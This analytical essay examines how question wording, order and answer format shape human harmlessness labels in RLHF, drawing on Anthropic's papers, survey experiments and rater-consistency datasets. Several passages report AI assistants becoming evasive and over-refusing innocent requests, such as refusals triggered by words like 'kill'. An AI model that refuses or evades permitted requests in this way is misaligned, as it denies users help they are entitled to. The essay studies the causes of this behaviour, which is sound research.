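Later in 2022, the Constitutional AI paper returned to the problem. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that an assistant could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. Bai and colleagues attributed this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasiveness, and offered two explanations for why the workers had done so.

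The main text of "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" says that Anthropic had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response, without mentioning evasiveness, and that this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive responses. A footnote gives another possible cause, which the RLHF paper had already argued for, that workers were asked to choose the more harmful response at each step.

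These can't both be accurate descriptions of the same question. The RLHF paper says repeatedly that workers chose the more harmful response, and Ganguli and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, describe the task the same way. The main text of *Constitutional AI* may be describing the labels after Anthropic had reversed them, or the early version of the task that confused people. The mistaken description persists in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which describes the workers as eliciting harmful responses and "choosing the more harmless of a pair". Anyone who relies on that description has no reason to suspect that the conversations were steered towards harm.

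The two explanations suggest different remedies. If workers lacked a reason to prefer a thoughtful refusal, a developer can add one sentence to the instruction. That will do little if workers rarely saw thoughtful refusals, in which case the developer needs conversations that include more of them.

Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose the first two responses about the neighbour's car had been "I can't answer that" and the suggestion about the council. Neither is harmful, but a worker asked for the more harmful one has to choose, and might pick the suggestion because it is longer and contains more to object to. A worker asked for the less harmful one might pick the refusal for the same reason. So when neither response is harmful, both questions can lead workers to favour evasive responses if the instructions don't address evasiveness. The audit suggests that such pairs were uncommon,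 which supports the explanation in the footnote.

The public data would allow a partial test, because no earlier choice has influenced the conversation on the first turn. If workers preferred bare refusals to good explanations even then, the lack of guidance on evasiveness would be a likely cause. If the preference appeared mainly on later turns, steering would be the more likely cause. The test would need enough pairs that compare a bare refusal with a good explanation.

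Other developers' models also refused excessively, so the "more harmful" question can't be the only cause. Lambert recalls that several prominent models released in 2023 refused innocent requests because they contained words such as "kill", and that Meta's Llama 2 chat models drew the most discussion. He attributes the behaviour to training methods combined with the guidelines developers used to select their data. It has since become less prominent, and the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

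### The new instruction and the smaller gap

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic ran new tests in which workers talked to two assistants at once and chose between their responses. Anthropic now told workers to prefer a thoughtful and transparent response over an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The new instruction applied only to these tests. The human harmlessness labels used for training had been collected earlier, so the reward models trained on them still learned from answers to the old question.

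The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated assistant should win ten times for every loss. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so one point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

Anthropic had trained one of the assistants on human labels for helpfulness alone and another on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The RLHF paper had reported a large gap in harmlessness between two such assistants, but the gap was much smaller in the new tests. Bai and colleagues suspected that the new instruction had lowered the score of the assistant trained on both, which was often evasive, and raised the score of the one trained only to be helpful.

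An instruction about ties can greatly change the measured Elo gap between two assistants, even when the assistants stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the helpful-only assistant gives the more harmful response in 60% of comparisons and loses all of them. In the other 40%, neither response is harmful. If workers prefer the evasive refusal in three-quarters of these ties, the assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness wins 90% of all comparisons, a gap of about 380 Elo points. If the new instruction makes workers reject the refusal in three-quarters of the ties, that assistant wins only 70%, and the gap falls to about 150.

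However, both the real assistants and the people judging them had changed. The earlier comparisons came mainly from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, while workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI carried out the new tests. The Surge AI workers may have viewed evasive answers differently before they read any instruction.

Anthropic had also improved the underlying language models and dropped an early training step, in which a model learned to imitate another model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Dropping that step might have made the helpful-only assistant more harmful, which would widen the gap. The effect of the better language models is harder to guess.

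The new tests also added opponents trained with AI feedback, and an Elo score summarises an assistant's results against all its opponents. If evasive refusals did especially badly against opponents that explained their objections, the score of the assistant trained on both would fall even if it still did well against the helpful-only one. We can't tell from the smaller gap how much difference the wording made, because so many things changed at once and no experiment varied only the instruction.

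*Constitutional AI* also reports a result that doesn't depend on comparing two papers. The harmlessness Elo scores of both human-feedback assistants fell late in training. Bai and colleagues thought the helpful-only assistant's score probably fell because the assistant became more willing to help with dangerous tasks. They suspected that the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored lower because it became more evasive.

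Another measure didn't use the new instruction. A language model trained on workers' ratings from 0 to 4 estimated how harmful each assistant's responses were on 64 red-team prompts, averaged over 256 responses to each prompt. On this measure, the helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training, while the assistant trained on both became steadily less harmful. So the assistant trained on both lost points for harmlessness in the tests with no sign that it was doing more harm, which is what a penalty for evasiveness would produce.

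This is the best evidence that the instruction mattered, but it isn't conclusive. Workers in the tests wrote their own messages, so they may have found faults that didn't show up with the 64 prompts. The scoring model was also trained on people's ratings of how well an attack had succeeded. An evasive refusal looks like a failed attack, so the model would have been unlikely to give it a bad score.

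The new instruction also complicates the paper's main finding, that workers judged assistants trained with AI feedback to be less harmful than the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels. The AI-feedback assistants were almost never evasive, and the new instruction favored responses that weren't evasive. The other assistant was trained on labels from people who had not been given that instruction. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the change in instruction, even if the new one was better. To measure how much, Anthropic would have had to randomly assign workers to the old or new instruction and have both groups judge the same responses.

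## Experiments on question wording, order and answer format

Survey researchers have studied the effects of question wording since at least the 1940s. Their usual method is the split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of the same question. Large random groups should hold much the same opinions, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the question.

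The method only works if the item wording, meaning the words of the prompt and responses, is the same for every group. The question wording is the wording of the instruction. Rewriting the safety advice in the festival example to say that mixing drugs could be fatal would change the item, and a labeller could reasonably judge it differently. Asking which response is more harmful, instead of which is less harmful, changes only the question. If the two questions produced contradictory labels for the same pair, at least one set of labels would be a poor guide to harm.

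### Forbidding and not allowing

One of the oldest findings is that more people will say something should not be allowed than will say it should be forbidden, although the two answers mean the same thing. In a study that Rugg published in 1941, 75% of people opposed allowing public speeches against democracy, but only 54% favored forbidding them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, which gives these percentages, lists Schuman and Presser (1981) among the researchers who later confirmed the effect. The effect has replicated unusually well. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages.

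Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, traces the asymmetry to how people turn an opinion into an answer. People hold similar attitudes under both wordings, but they are more willing to say "no" to forbidding something than "yes" to allowing it. If the people in Rugg's study were lined up from most to least opposed to the speeches, the first 54% would forbid them, the next 21% would neither forbid nor allow them, and the last 25% would allow them.

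Labellers who rate one response at a time might do the same. If asked whether the festival safety advice is harmful, someone with mild doubts might say no, because "harmful" is a strong word. Asked whether it is harmless, the same person might also say no. The response would count as safe under the first question and unsafe under the second.

A labeller comparing two responses has to pick one, and any reluctance to use a strong word applies equally to both. The forbid/allow asymmetry therefore predicts that asking which response is "more harmful" or "less harmful" will make little or no difference to the labels, while asking whether a single response is "harmful" or "harmless" will make a difference. Both predictions are inferred from questions about public policy.

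Question wording can also affect how people weigh what they read. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments in which a total of 655 people read arguments for and against things such as euthanasia and genetically modified crops. People considering whether to forbid something changed their minds more than people considering whether to allow it. In one experiment, they also judged the arguments on the two sides more evenly. Labellers also read material before answering, so the question could affect what they notice in the responses as well as how they report their opinion.

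Single words can also change answers, though not everywhere. In a 1974 telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against religion. When the question was whether he should be allowed to speak, 65.8% said yes. The figure was 71.7% when the question was whether he should be allowed "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. Silber and colleagues concluded that the effect appears only where people value freedom especially highly. If "ethical" or "offensive" works like "freedom", rewording an instruction could change the labels in one country but not in another.

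### Choosing and rejecting

Research on choosing and rejecting offers a closer parallel to asking which response is more harmful or asking which is less harmful. With only two options, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir tested whether people treat the two tasks as equivalent.

In one of his problems, participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent had an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, lots of work travel and an extremely active social life. The second parent was chosen by 64% of participants when the question was who should get custody, and by 55% when it was who should be denied custody.

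These percentages add up to 119%, but they would add up to about 100% if the two questions were equivalent. Shafir called the second parent the "enriched" option because it had more good points and more bad points. In his compatibility explanation, people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, and the enriched option gives them more of both.

Shafir found the same pattern in all eight of his problems. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated them with 1,026 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For the seven problems with two options, the share who chose the enriched option plus the share who rejected it came to:

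| Problem | Shafir (1993) | Replication (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Child custody | 119% | 101.8% |
| Holiday destination | 115% | 95.8% |
| Course to take | 110% | 95.1% |
| Lotteries, first pair | 125% | 113.0% |
| Lotteries, second pair | 117% | 118.6% |
| Ice cream flavour | 117% | 103.3% |
| Election candidates | 113% | 80.2% |

Shafir's result clearly replicated only in the two lottery problems. The election problem and an eighth problem with three lotteries showed the opposite effect, and the remaining four showed no reliable effect. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, tested only the custody problem and found the opposite of Shafir's result.

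Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the materials were out of date. People who rated the parents' attributes now saw several of the supposedly neutral ones, such as average working hours, as quite positive. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions of the custody problem with updated attributes and tested each on more than 550 people. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. The total for the second was 119%. This is good evidence that the effect can still occur, but it comes from only one of the eight problems, and Shafir and Cheek picked the attributes to suit the theory.

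Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favours another explanation. People may simply be less accurate when they reject, because rejecting takes more effort. Suppose that 50 + x per cent of people prefer option A, and that all of them pick it when choosing. When they are rejecting, noise moves the result r points closer to an even split, so 50 − x + r per cent reject A. The total for A is then

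(50 + x) + (50 − x + r) = 100 + r

The more popular option gets more than 100% and the less popular one gets less than 100%, whether or not either is enriched. This fits the replication's results on the lottery problems, where the enriched option was popular, and on the election problem, where the enriched candidate was unpopular.

Ganzach argues that Shafir's original results fit both explanations equally well, but this doesn't seem true of the election problem. In 1993, only 21% voted for the enriched candidate and 92% voted against, so the two shares add up to 113% even though the option was unpopular. Noise also can't explain why majorities chose the enriched parent both when awarding custody and when denying it. Noise can move a 71% majority towards 50%, but it can't cause the shift past 50% that occurred in Shafir and Cheek's first version. Both processes probably occur, and which one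 dominates may depend on the options and on how much effort people make.

The difference matters to a developer because noise adds random error, while compatibility shifts answers in one direction and can change which option wins. If a noisier question reduces a 70% majority to 60%, the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41, but the same response still wins. In Shafir and Cheek's first version, the enriched parent leads by 0.90 when people choose which parent to award custody to, and trails by 0.28 when they choose which parent to deny it to. A reward model would therefore score the enriched parent higher than the other parent if trained on the award answers, and lower if trained on the deny answers.

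"More harmful" and "less harmful" are descriptions, so judging which one applies isn't quite the same as choosing or rejecting. But Downs and Shafir (1999), in *Why some are perceived as more confident and more insecure*, found a similar pattern when people judged opposite traits. When American respondents compared Ronald Reagan with former British prime minister John Major, 61% picked Reagan as more confident and 71% picked him as more insecure. They knew far more about Reagan, so they could more easily think of examples of either trait.

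In the festival example, the safety advice is the enriched response. A labeller looking for harm might object to its discussion of illegal drug use, while a labeller looking for harmlessness might approve of its advice against taking the drug. The refusal, "I can't answer that", gives either labeller little reason to pick it. If compatibility applies, labellers will pick the advice more often under both questions. Asking which response is more harmful would then produce more labels in favour of the refusal than asking which is less harmful.

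That could partly explain why Anthropic's assistants became evasive, but it is an inference from experiments on custody cases and famous people. The effect also applies only when one response has clear points for and against it. Acceptable answers were rare among the responses that Anthropic's workers labelled less harmful, so it may have influenced few pairs.

If noise is the main cause, the harder question will produce narrower majorities, but it isn't obvious which question is harder. Ganzach treats rejecting as the harder task, which might suggest that it is harder to pick the more harmful response. However, some of Anthropic's workers found it confusing to pick the less harmful response while trying to provoke a harmful one.

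### Order and layout

When labellers answer several questions about the same item, an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters. The share rose to 73% among people who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, presumably because they wanted to be even-handed. Silber and colleagues report that only 13 of 36 later replications found a statistically significant effect, although the combined data showed it clearly.

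Question order can also affect labels for harmful text. Beck and colleagues (2022) had annotators judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. According to the summary in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), annotators coded 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen.

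According to the summary, the converse holds for offensive language, but its figures don't show that. Annotators coded 35.4% of tweets as offensive when that question came second and 33.8% when it came first. The 39.3% for hate speech and the 33.8% for offensive language may have been swapped, which would make the drop in hate speech larger.

Kern and colleagues tested in a follow-up experiment whether such differences affect models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through the Prolific platform and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, and each labelled up to 50 tweets. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets, and three annotators per layout labelled each tweet.

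| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest rate of hate speech was a quarter higher than the lowest, even though the definitions and tweets were the same. Order mattered less than in the earlier experiment. When annotators judged a tweet on two consecutive screens, putting the hate speech question first raised the rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (t = 5.93). But a simple comparison of the two rates, with about 9,000 labels each, gives a t of only about 2, so the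 evidence for this effect may be weaker than reported.

The one-screen layout, where annotators could tick hate speech, offensive language or both, produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people ticked one box and moved on. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Seeing the categories together may instead have made annotators exaggerate the distinction between them. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and they regretted not including a version with the boxes in reverse order.

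In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the one-screen layout produced the highest rate of offensive-language labels, 40.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that a single screen always lowers the rate, and can't correct old labels by adding a fixed percentage.

For each layout, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the labels. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets, tested on the other 750, and averaged the results of ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing scores 0.5.

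On test labels from all five layouts, the models trained on one-screen labels scored 0.772 for offensive language, while those trained on labels from the other layouts scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. The models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which gives little sign that they had learned patterns specific to one layout.

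The models' predictions provide clearer evidence. On offensive language, the one-screen models agreed with the other models at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the other models agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The layout affected what the models classified as offensive, even though the tweets and definitions were the same. On hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no layout stood out so clearly.

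Fatigue may have affected the labels too. In the last two layouts in the table, annotators went through all their tweets twice. Models trained on the hate speech labels from the second pass needed more examples to reach acceptable accuracy, but this result comes from a single training run for each amount of data.

Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best. They recommend using several, so that the quirks of one don't affect the whole dataset. A project that asks about helpfulness and harmlessness could vary which question comes first and whether both appear on the same screen.

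### Changing what the question asks about

Reordering questions doesn't change their meaning, but a developer can also change the criterion, which is the quality labellers are supposed to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

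People can sensibly compare the paths by the points scored so far, which the researchers call partial return, or by how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which they call regret. For example, one path might pick up a coin but lead away from the destination, while the other scores nothing yet but takes the best route. The first path then has the higher partial return but also the higher regret.

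They randomly assigned nine participants to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes brought participants' choices closer to what partial return would predict. The effect was small but statistically significant (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices in the intended direction, but too little to rule out chance. Reward models trained on answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal play more often than models trained on answers to the neutral question.

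In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. Ten participants answered each question, including "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this wording would make people consider both the points scored so far and where the vehicle had ended up. It had no significant effect on whether they did, but it significantly shifted choices towards the path with better decisions. Even a carefully worded question can lead people to apply a criterion its author didn't intend.

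With nine or ten people per question, the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. Training had a much stronger effect. When ten participants learned to calculate either criterion and practised applying it, their choices moved towards it (p < 0.01 for both). A developer who wants labellers to use a particular definition of harm may need to teach it with examples rather than rely on a phrase in the question.

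The delivery game didn't involve harm, but a question about harm can also ask labellers to judge either outcomes or decisions. Suppose a user claims to be a nurse and asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative. One response gives the dose and the other asks for more details first. If the user is a nurse, the first response may do no harm, but a labeller could still think it showed poor judgement. So "Which response is more likely to lead to harm?" and "Which response shows worse judgement about harm?" might get different answers. Players of the game knew exactly how many points everything was worth. Labellers have no set values for harm, so they may rely more on the wording to decide what matters, though the experiment didn't test this.

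Labellers' beliefs about the purpose of their work can also affect their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgements when they think their answers will train an AI system, because they want it to learn particular norms. Mentioning training in the instructions could therefore change the labels even if the criterion stays the same.

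### Ties and ratings

A developer also has to decide which answers to allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people compare the two festival responses. Thirty think the safety advice is less harmful, ten think the refusal is, and sixty can't tell. The Bradley-Terry score gap then depends on how the developer handles the sixty:

| Treatment of the undecided labellers | Votes for the advice | Votes for the refusal | Score gap in favour of the advice |
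|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 | 10 | 1.10 |
| Count each as half a vote for both | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Make them choose, and they split evenly | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Make them choose, and three-quarters pick the refusal | 45 | 55 | −0.20 |

Leaving out undecided labellers makes the majority look more decisive than it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers, although the standard training formula can count a tie as half a vote for each response. Forcing undecided labellers to choose doesn't systematically favour either response if they choose at random. But if most of them use the same shortcut, such as picking the shorter response, their choices favour one side and can change which response wins.

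If ties are allowed, a tired labeller can press "can't tell" without reading anything. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave false answers to avoid extra questions. Labellers could do the same if an interface asked for a category and a written reason only after they marked a response as harmful. "Harmless" would then be the quickest answer, and labellers in a hurry would have an incentive to overuse it. Asking a follow-up of about the same length after either answer would remove that incentive.

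Question wording probably affects ratings and comparisons differently. A rating depends on how bad something must be before the labeller calls it harmful, and the forbid/allow asymmetry would affect that threshold. A comparison doesn't require the threshold, but seeing two responses side by side may make a trivial difference look important. Kern and colleagues suspected a similar effect when their layout showed the categories on one screen.

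A developer could ask labellers both to compare two responses and to rate each one. Chandrashekar and colleagues had participants choose or reject an option and then rate each one from 0 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). They avoided the word "attractive" because people might associate it with choosing. Rating AI responses in this way would show when both were harmful. However, people who have just picked one response may adjust their ratings to justify the choice, so it would be better to have some labellers give the ratings first. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to give ratings or comparisons, or to make comparisons with or without the option of a tie, so they don't show which format gives the most accurate labels.

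### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave labellers the same pairs of AI responses and randomly assigned them to pick either the "more harmful" or the "less harmful" one. The tweet experiments come closest in subject matter, but their annotators judged one tweet at a time. Research on choosing and rejecting has the most similar question format, but its results have been hard to repeat and don't concern harmful text. Together, these studies give good reason to suspect that the wording matters, but no way to estimate how many harmlessness labels it would change.

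A direct test could use Shafir's method of adding percentages. For each pair, researchers would add the share of labellers who called the detailed response less harmful under one question to the share who called it more harmful under the other. A total near 100% would suggest that the questions are interchangeable for that pair. If compatibility explains the difference, the total should exceed 100% for detailed responses with points both for and against them, even when most labellers prefer the refusal. If noise explains it, the total should exceed 100% for whichever response does better under the easier question.

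To separate these explanations, the test would need some pairs where the detailed response is popular and others where it isn't. If opinion on a pair is fairly evenly divided, about 400 people per question would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a total of 110%, and detecting 105% would take about 1,600 per question. Having each labeller judge many pairs would make the test cheaper, but their habits would carry over from pair to pair, so 400 labels from 20 people would be much weaker evidence than 400 labels from 400 people.

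## Whether labellers hold a stable judgement to report

A labeller may never have thought about whether an assistant should give safety advice to somebody who plans to take an illegal drug. They will still pick a response, because the task requires a choice, and they might pick the other response next week. Research on question wording usually assumes instead that people have an opinion and that the question changes how they report it.

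### Answering without an opinion

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), traces this problem to a 1964 study of public opinion. Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only weak correlations on several issues. Many people seemed to have answered almost at random, which suggested they had no settled view to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

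In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued for a milder version, in which people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Experiments have found that the same person may choose A over B and then rate B higher. People also choose differently depending on whether they read about a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

For the festival pair, a labeller with no view might pick a response almost at random. Another might care about keeping people alive and about not assisting a crime, but not have decided which matters more. This person might pick the safety advice if the previous pair concerned an overdose, and the refusal if it concerned a drug dealer.

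A constructed preference can still be useful for training. If this labeller would pick the advice three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 1.10, the same as if three-quarters of labellers always picked it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. They object to training in the same way on answers that reflect no preference or that change with surface features such as the order of the responses.

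Labellers may also base a judgement on what they believe about the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the driver is skilled, so a labeller has to guess how well the AI will drive after training. The researchers also shifted study participants' preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the AI's abilities.

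The same thing could happen with harmlessness labels, although that study didn't concern them. Someone who thinks that chatbots often get drug facts wrong has a good reason to prefer the refusal in the festival example. They might change their preference after reading that chatbots have become more accurate, even though their values haven't changed.

### Contradictory ratings in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for cases where one person had rated the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They found 44 such pairs of ratings and sorted them by probable cause:

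| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

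The researchers looked only at ratings that differed, so the 57% is not the share of all PRISM ratings that are non-attitudes, and the classification can't show how often people repeated a rating consistently. One person could also supply several cases. For example, the three ratings of the reply to "Hello" make three pairs, all more than 15 points apart.

The broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but an appendix applies the same similarity threshold to nearly 44,000 pairs and gives 55%. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves, because the two responses in a pair could be different, and a person who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is being consistent. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had matching responses.

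The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. They generally called a rating a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any plausible preference about the content, so they predictably put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. Of the four cases on value-laden subjects, they classed three as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

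PRISM supplied no example of a non-attitude on a moral question. It did show that people can rate trivial exchanges erratically. One reply scored 10 on one occasion and 100 on another, though a careless click could explain the difference.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The evidence on harm comes from another dataset, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, then judged how harmful that would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. The median rater took 65 minutes to rate the prompts and answer 60 other questions, or less than 20 seconds per item.

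Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. A program that scores the similarity of sentences found seven pairs above their threshold. One researcher then decided that three of the pairs made the same request in different words:

| Subject of the pair | Average rating, first prompt | Average rating, second prompt | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
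|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three subjects, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. Another 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and the remaining 70.8% by 15 or less. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

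The averages suggest different causes for the two higher rates. Individual ratings of the app prompts often differed a lot, but the averages were almost equal. Some people must have rated the first prompt higher and others the second, as random error would produce. The reactor averages are 15 points apart, so people tended to rate the same prompt higher, and the prompts may really differ. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like an engineer's goal, although it also involves suppressing the automatic shutdown.

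How Li and colleagues made the dataset is another reason to doubt that the pairs are equivalent. They had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, rising in steps from benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked the final 150 prompts, with at most two versions of any starting prompt. If both reactor prompts came from the same starting prompt, the model wrote them to differ in harm. A high similarity score can't rule out that difference, since changing a few words can make a request much more dangerous.

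Even if the pairs are equivalent, the 16.7% has no baseline. Some people would probably move by more than 30 points if they rated an identical prompt twice. If 15% did, the change of wording would explain almost none of the result.

In the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt more harmful. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a non-attitude, but acknowledge that the person may have been confused about the scale.

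A further survey of 15 people used two pairs of prompts with different wording. Average ratings of the two versions differed by 17.7 points, but only two participants (about 13%) gave ratings 15 or more points apart. These results are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to add much.

### Why strict raters look more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. They gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The less consistent half gave prompts harm ratings that were 13.19 points lower on average. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the claim is right, inconsistency biases harmlessness labels towards leniency.

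However, the inconsistency score doesn't count contradictions. The researchers used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings

An inconsistency score of 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts. Lower scores count as more consistent, and most raters averaged below 1. But Li and colleagues chose prompts within each theme to cover the whole range of harmfulness. Someone who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for self-harm instructions will therefore get a high inconsistency score for distinguishing between them.

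The score may also favour strict raters, because someone who puts nearly every harmful prompt at the top of the scale has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's own baseline partly solves this, because if all of their ratings fall between 90 and 100, both variances are small and the score isn't automatically low. But the problem remains if a person's ratings cluster at the top only in the more harmful themes.

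Imagine two people who give every prompt either 0 or 100. The strict one gives 100 to 70% of all prompts and to 90% of those about self-harm. The lenient one gives 100 to 30% of all prompts and to 50% of those about self-harm. The variance of such ratings is 10,000 × share × (1 − share), where "share" is the proportion rated 100:

| | Variance across all prompts | Variance within self-harm | Inconsistency |
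|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2,100 | 900 | 0.43 |
| Lenient rater | 2,100 | 2,500 | 1.19 |

The two raters could agree completely about which prompts are worse and differ only in their threshold for calling a prompt harmful, even though the lenient rater looks nearly three times as inconsistent as the other.

The pattern would reverse in a theme milder than average, but the prompts in a theme are probably worse than average, because the themes are categories of harm and the baseline also includes prompts that fit none of them. Part of the −0.65 correlation may therefore come from how the score works. Ghafouri and colleagues tested other thresholds for similarity and score differences in their appendices, but they don't report a test of this explanation. The best test would use repeated ratings of the same prompts, which PluriHarms doesn't contain.

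They also report that removing the most inconsistent raters, in practice half of all raters, flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict on each prompt, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

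Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11.3%, well below 18.6%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be how often the two halves disagree. Any two groups would disagree on some prompts, and the researchers don't say how many flips to expect from halves chosen at random. The dataset also has unusually many borderline prompts, since Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of all prompts from the middle three of the eleven harm levels. An ordinary dataset would probably have fewer flips.

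Dropping the less consistent half of the raters also makes the labels stricter, which improves them only if the strict raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, though a simpler explanation for many contradictory ratings, can't explain all of them. They say inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and vary with the content and wording of the prompt.

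The inconsistency doesn't seem to come only from a few lazy workers. The researchers found no separate group of bad raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Occasional lapses could still contribute, because attention checks mostly catch people who are careless throughout. Someone can pass them and still misread one prompt in twenty, particularly in a session of more than an hour. The researchers don't give separate figures for people who passed the checks, so it's hard to tell how much inconsistency remains among them.

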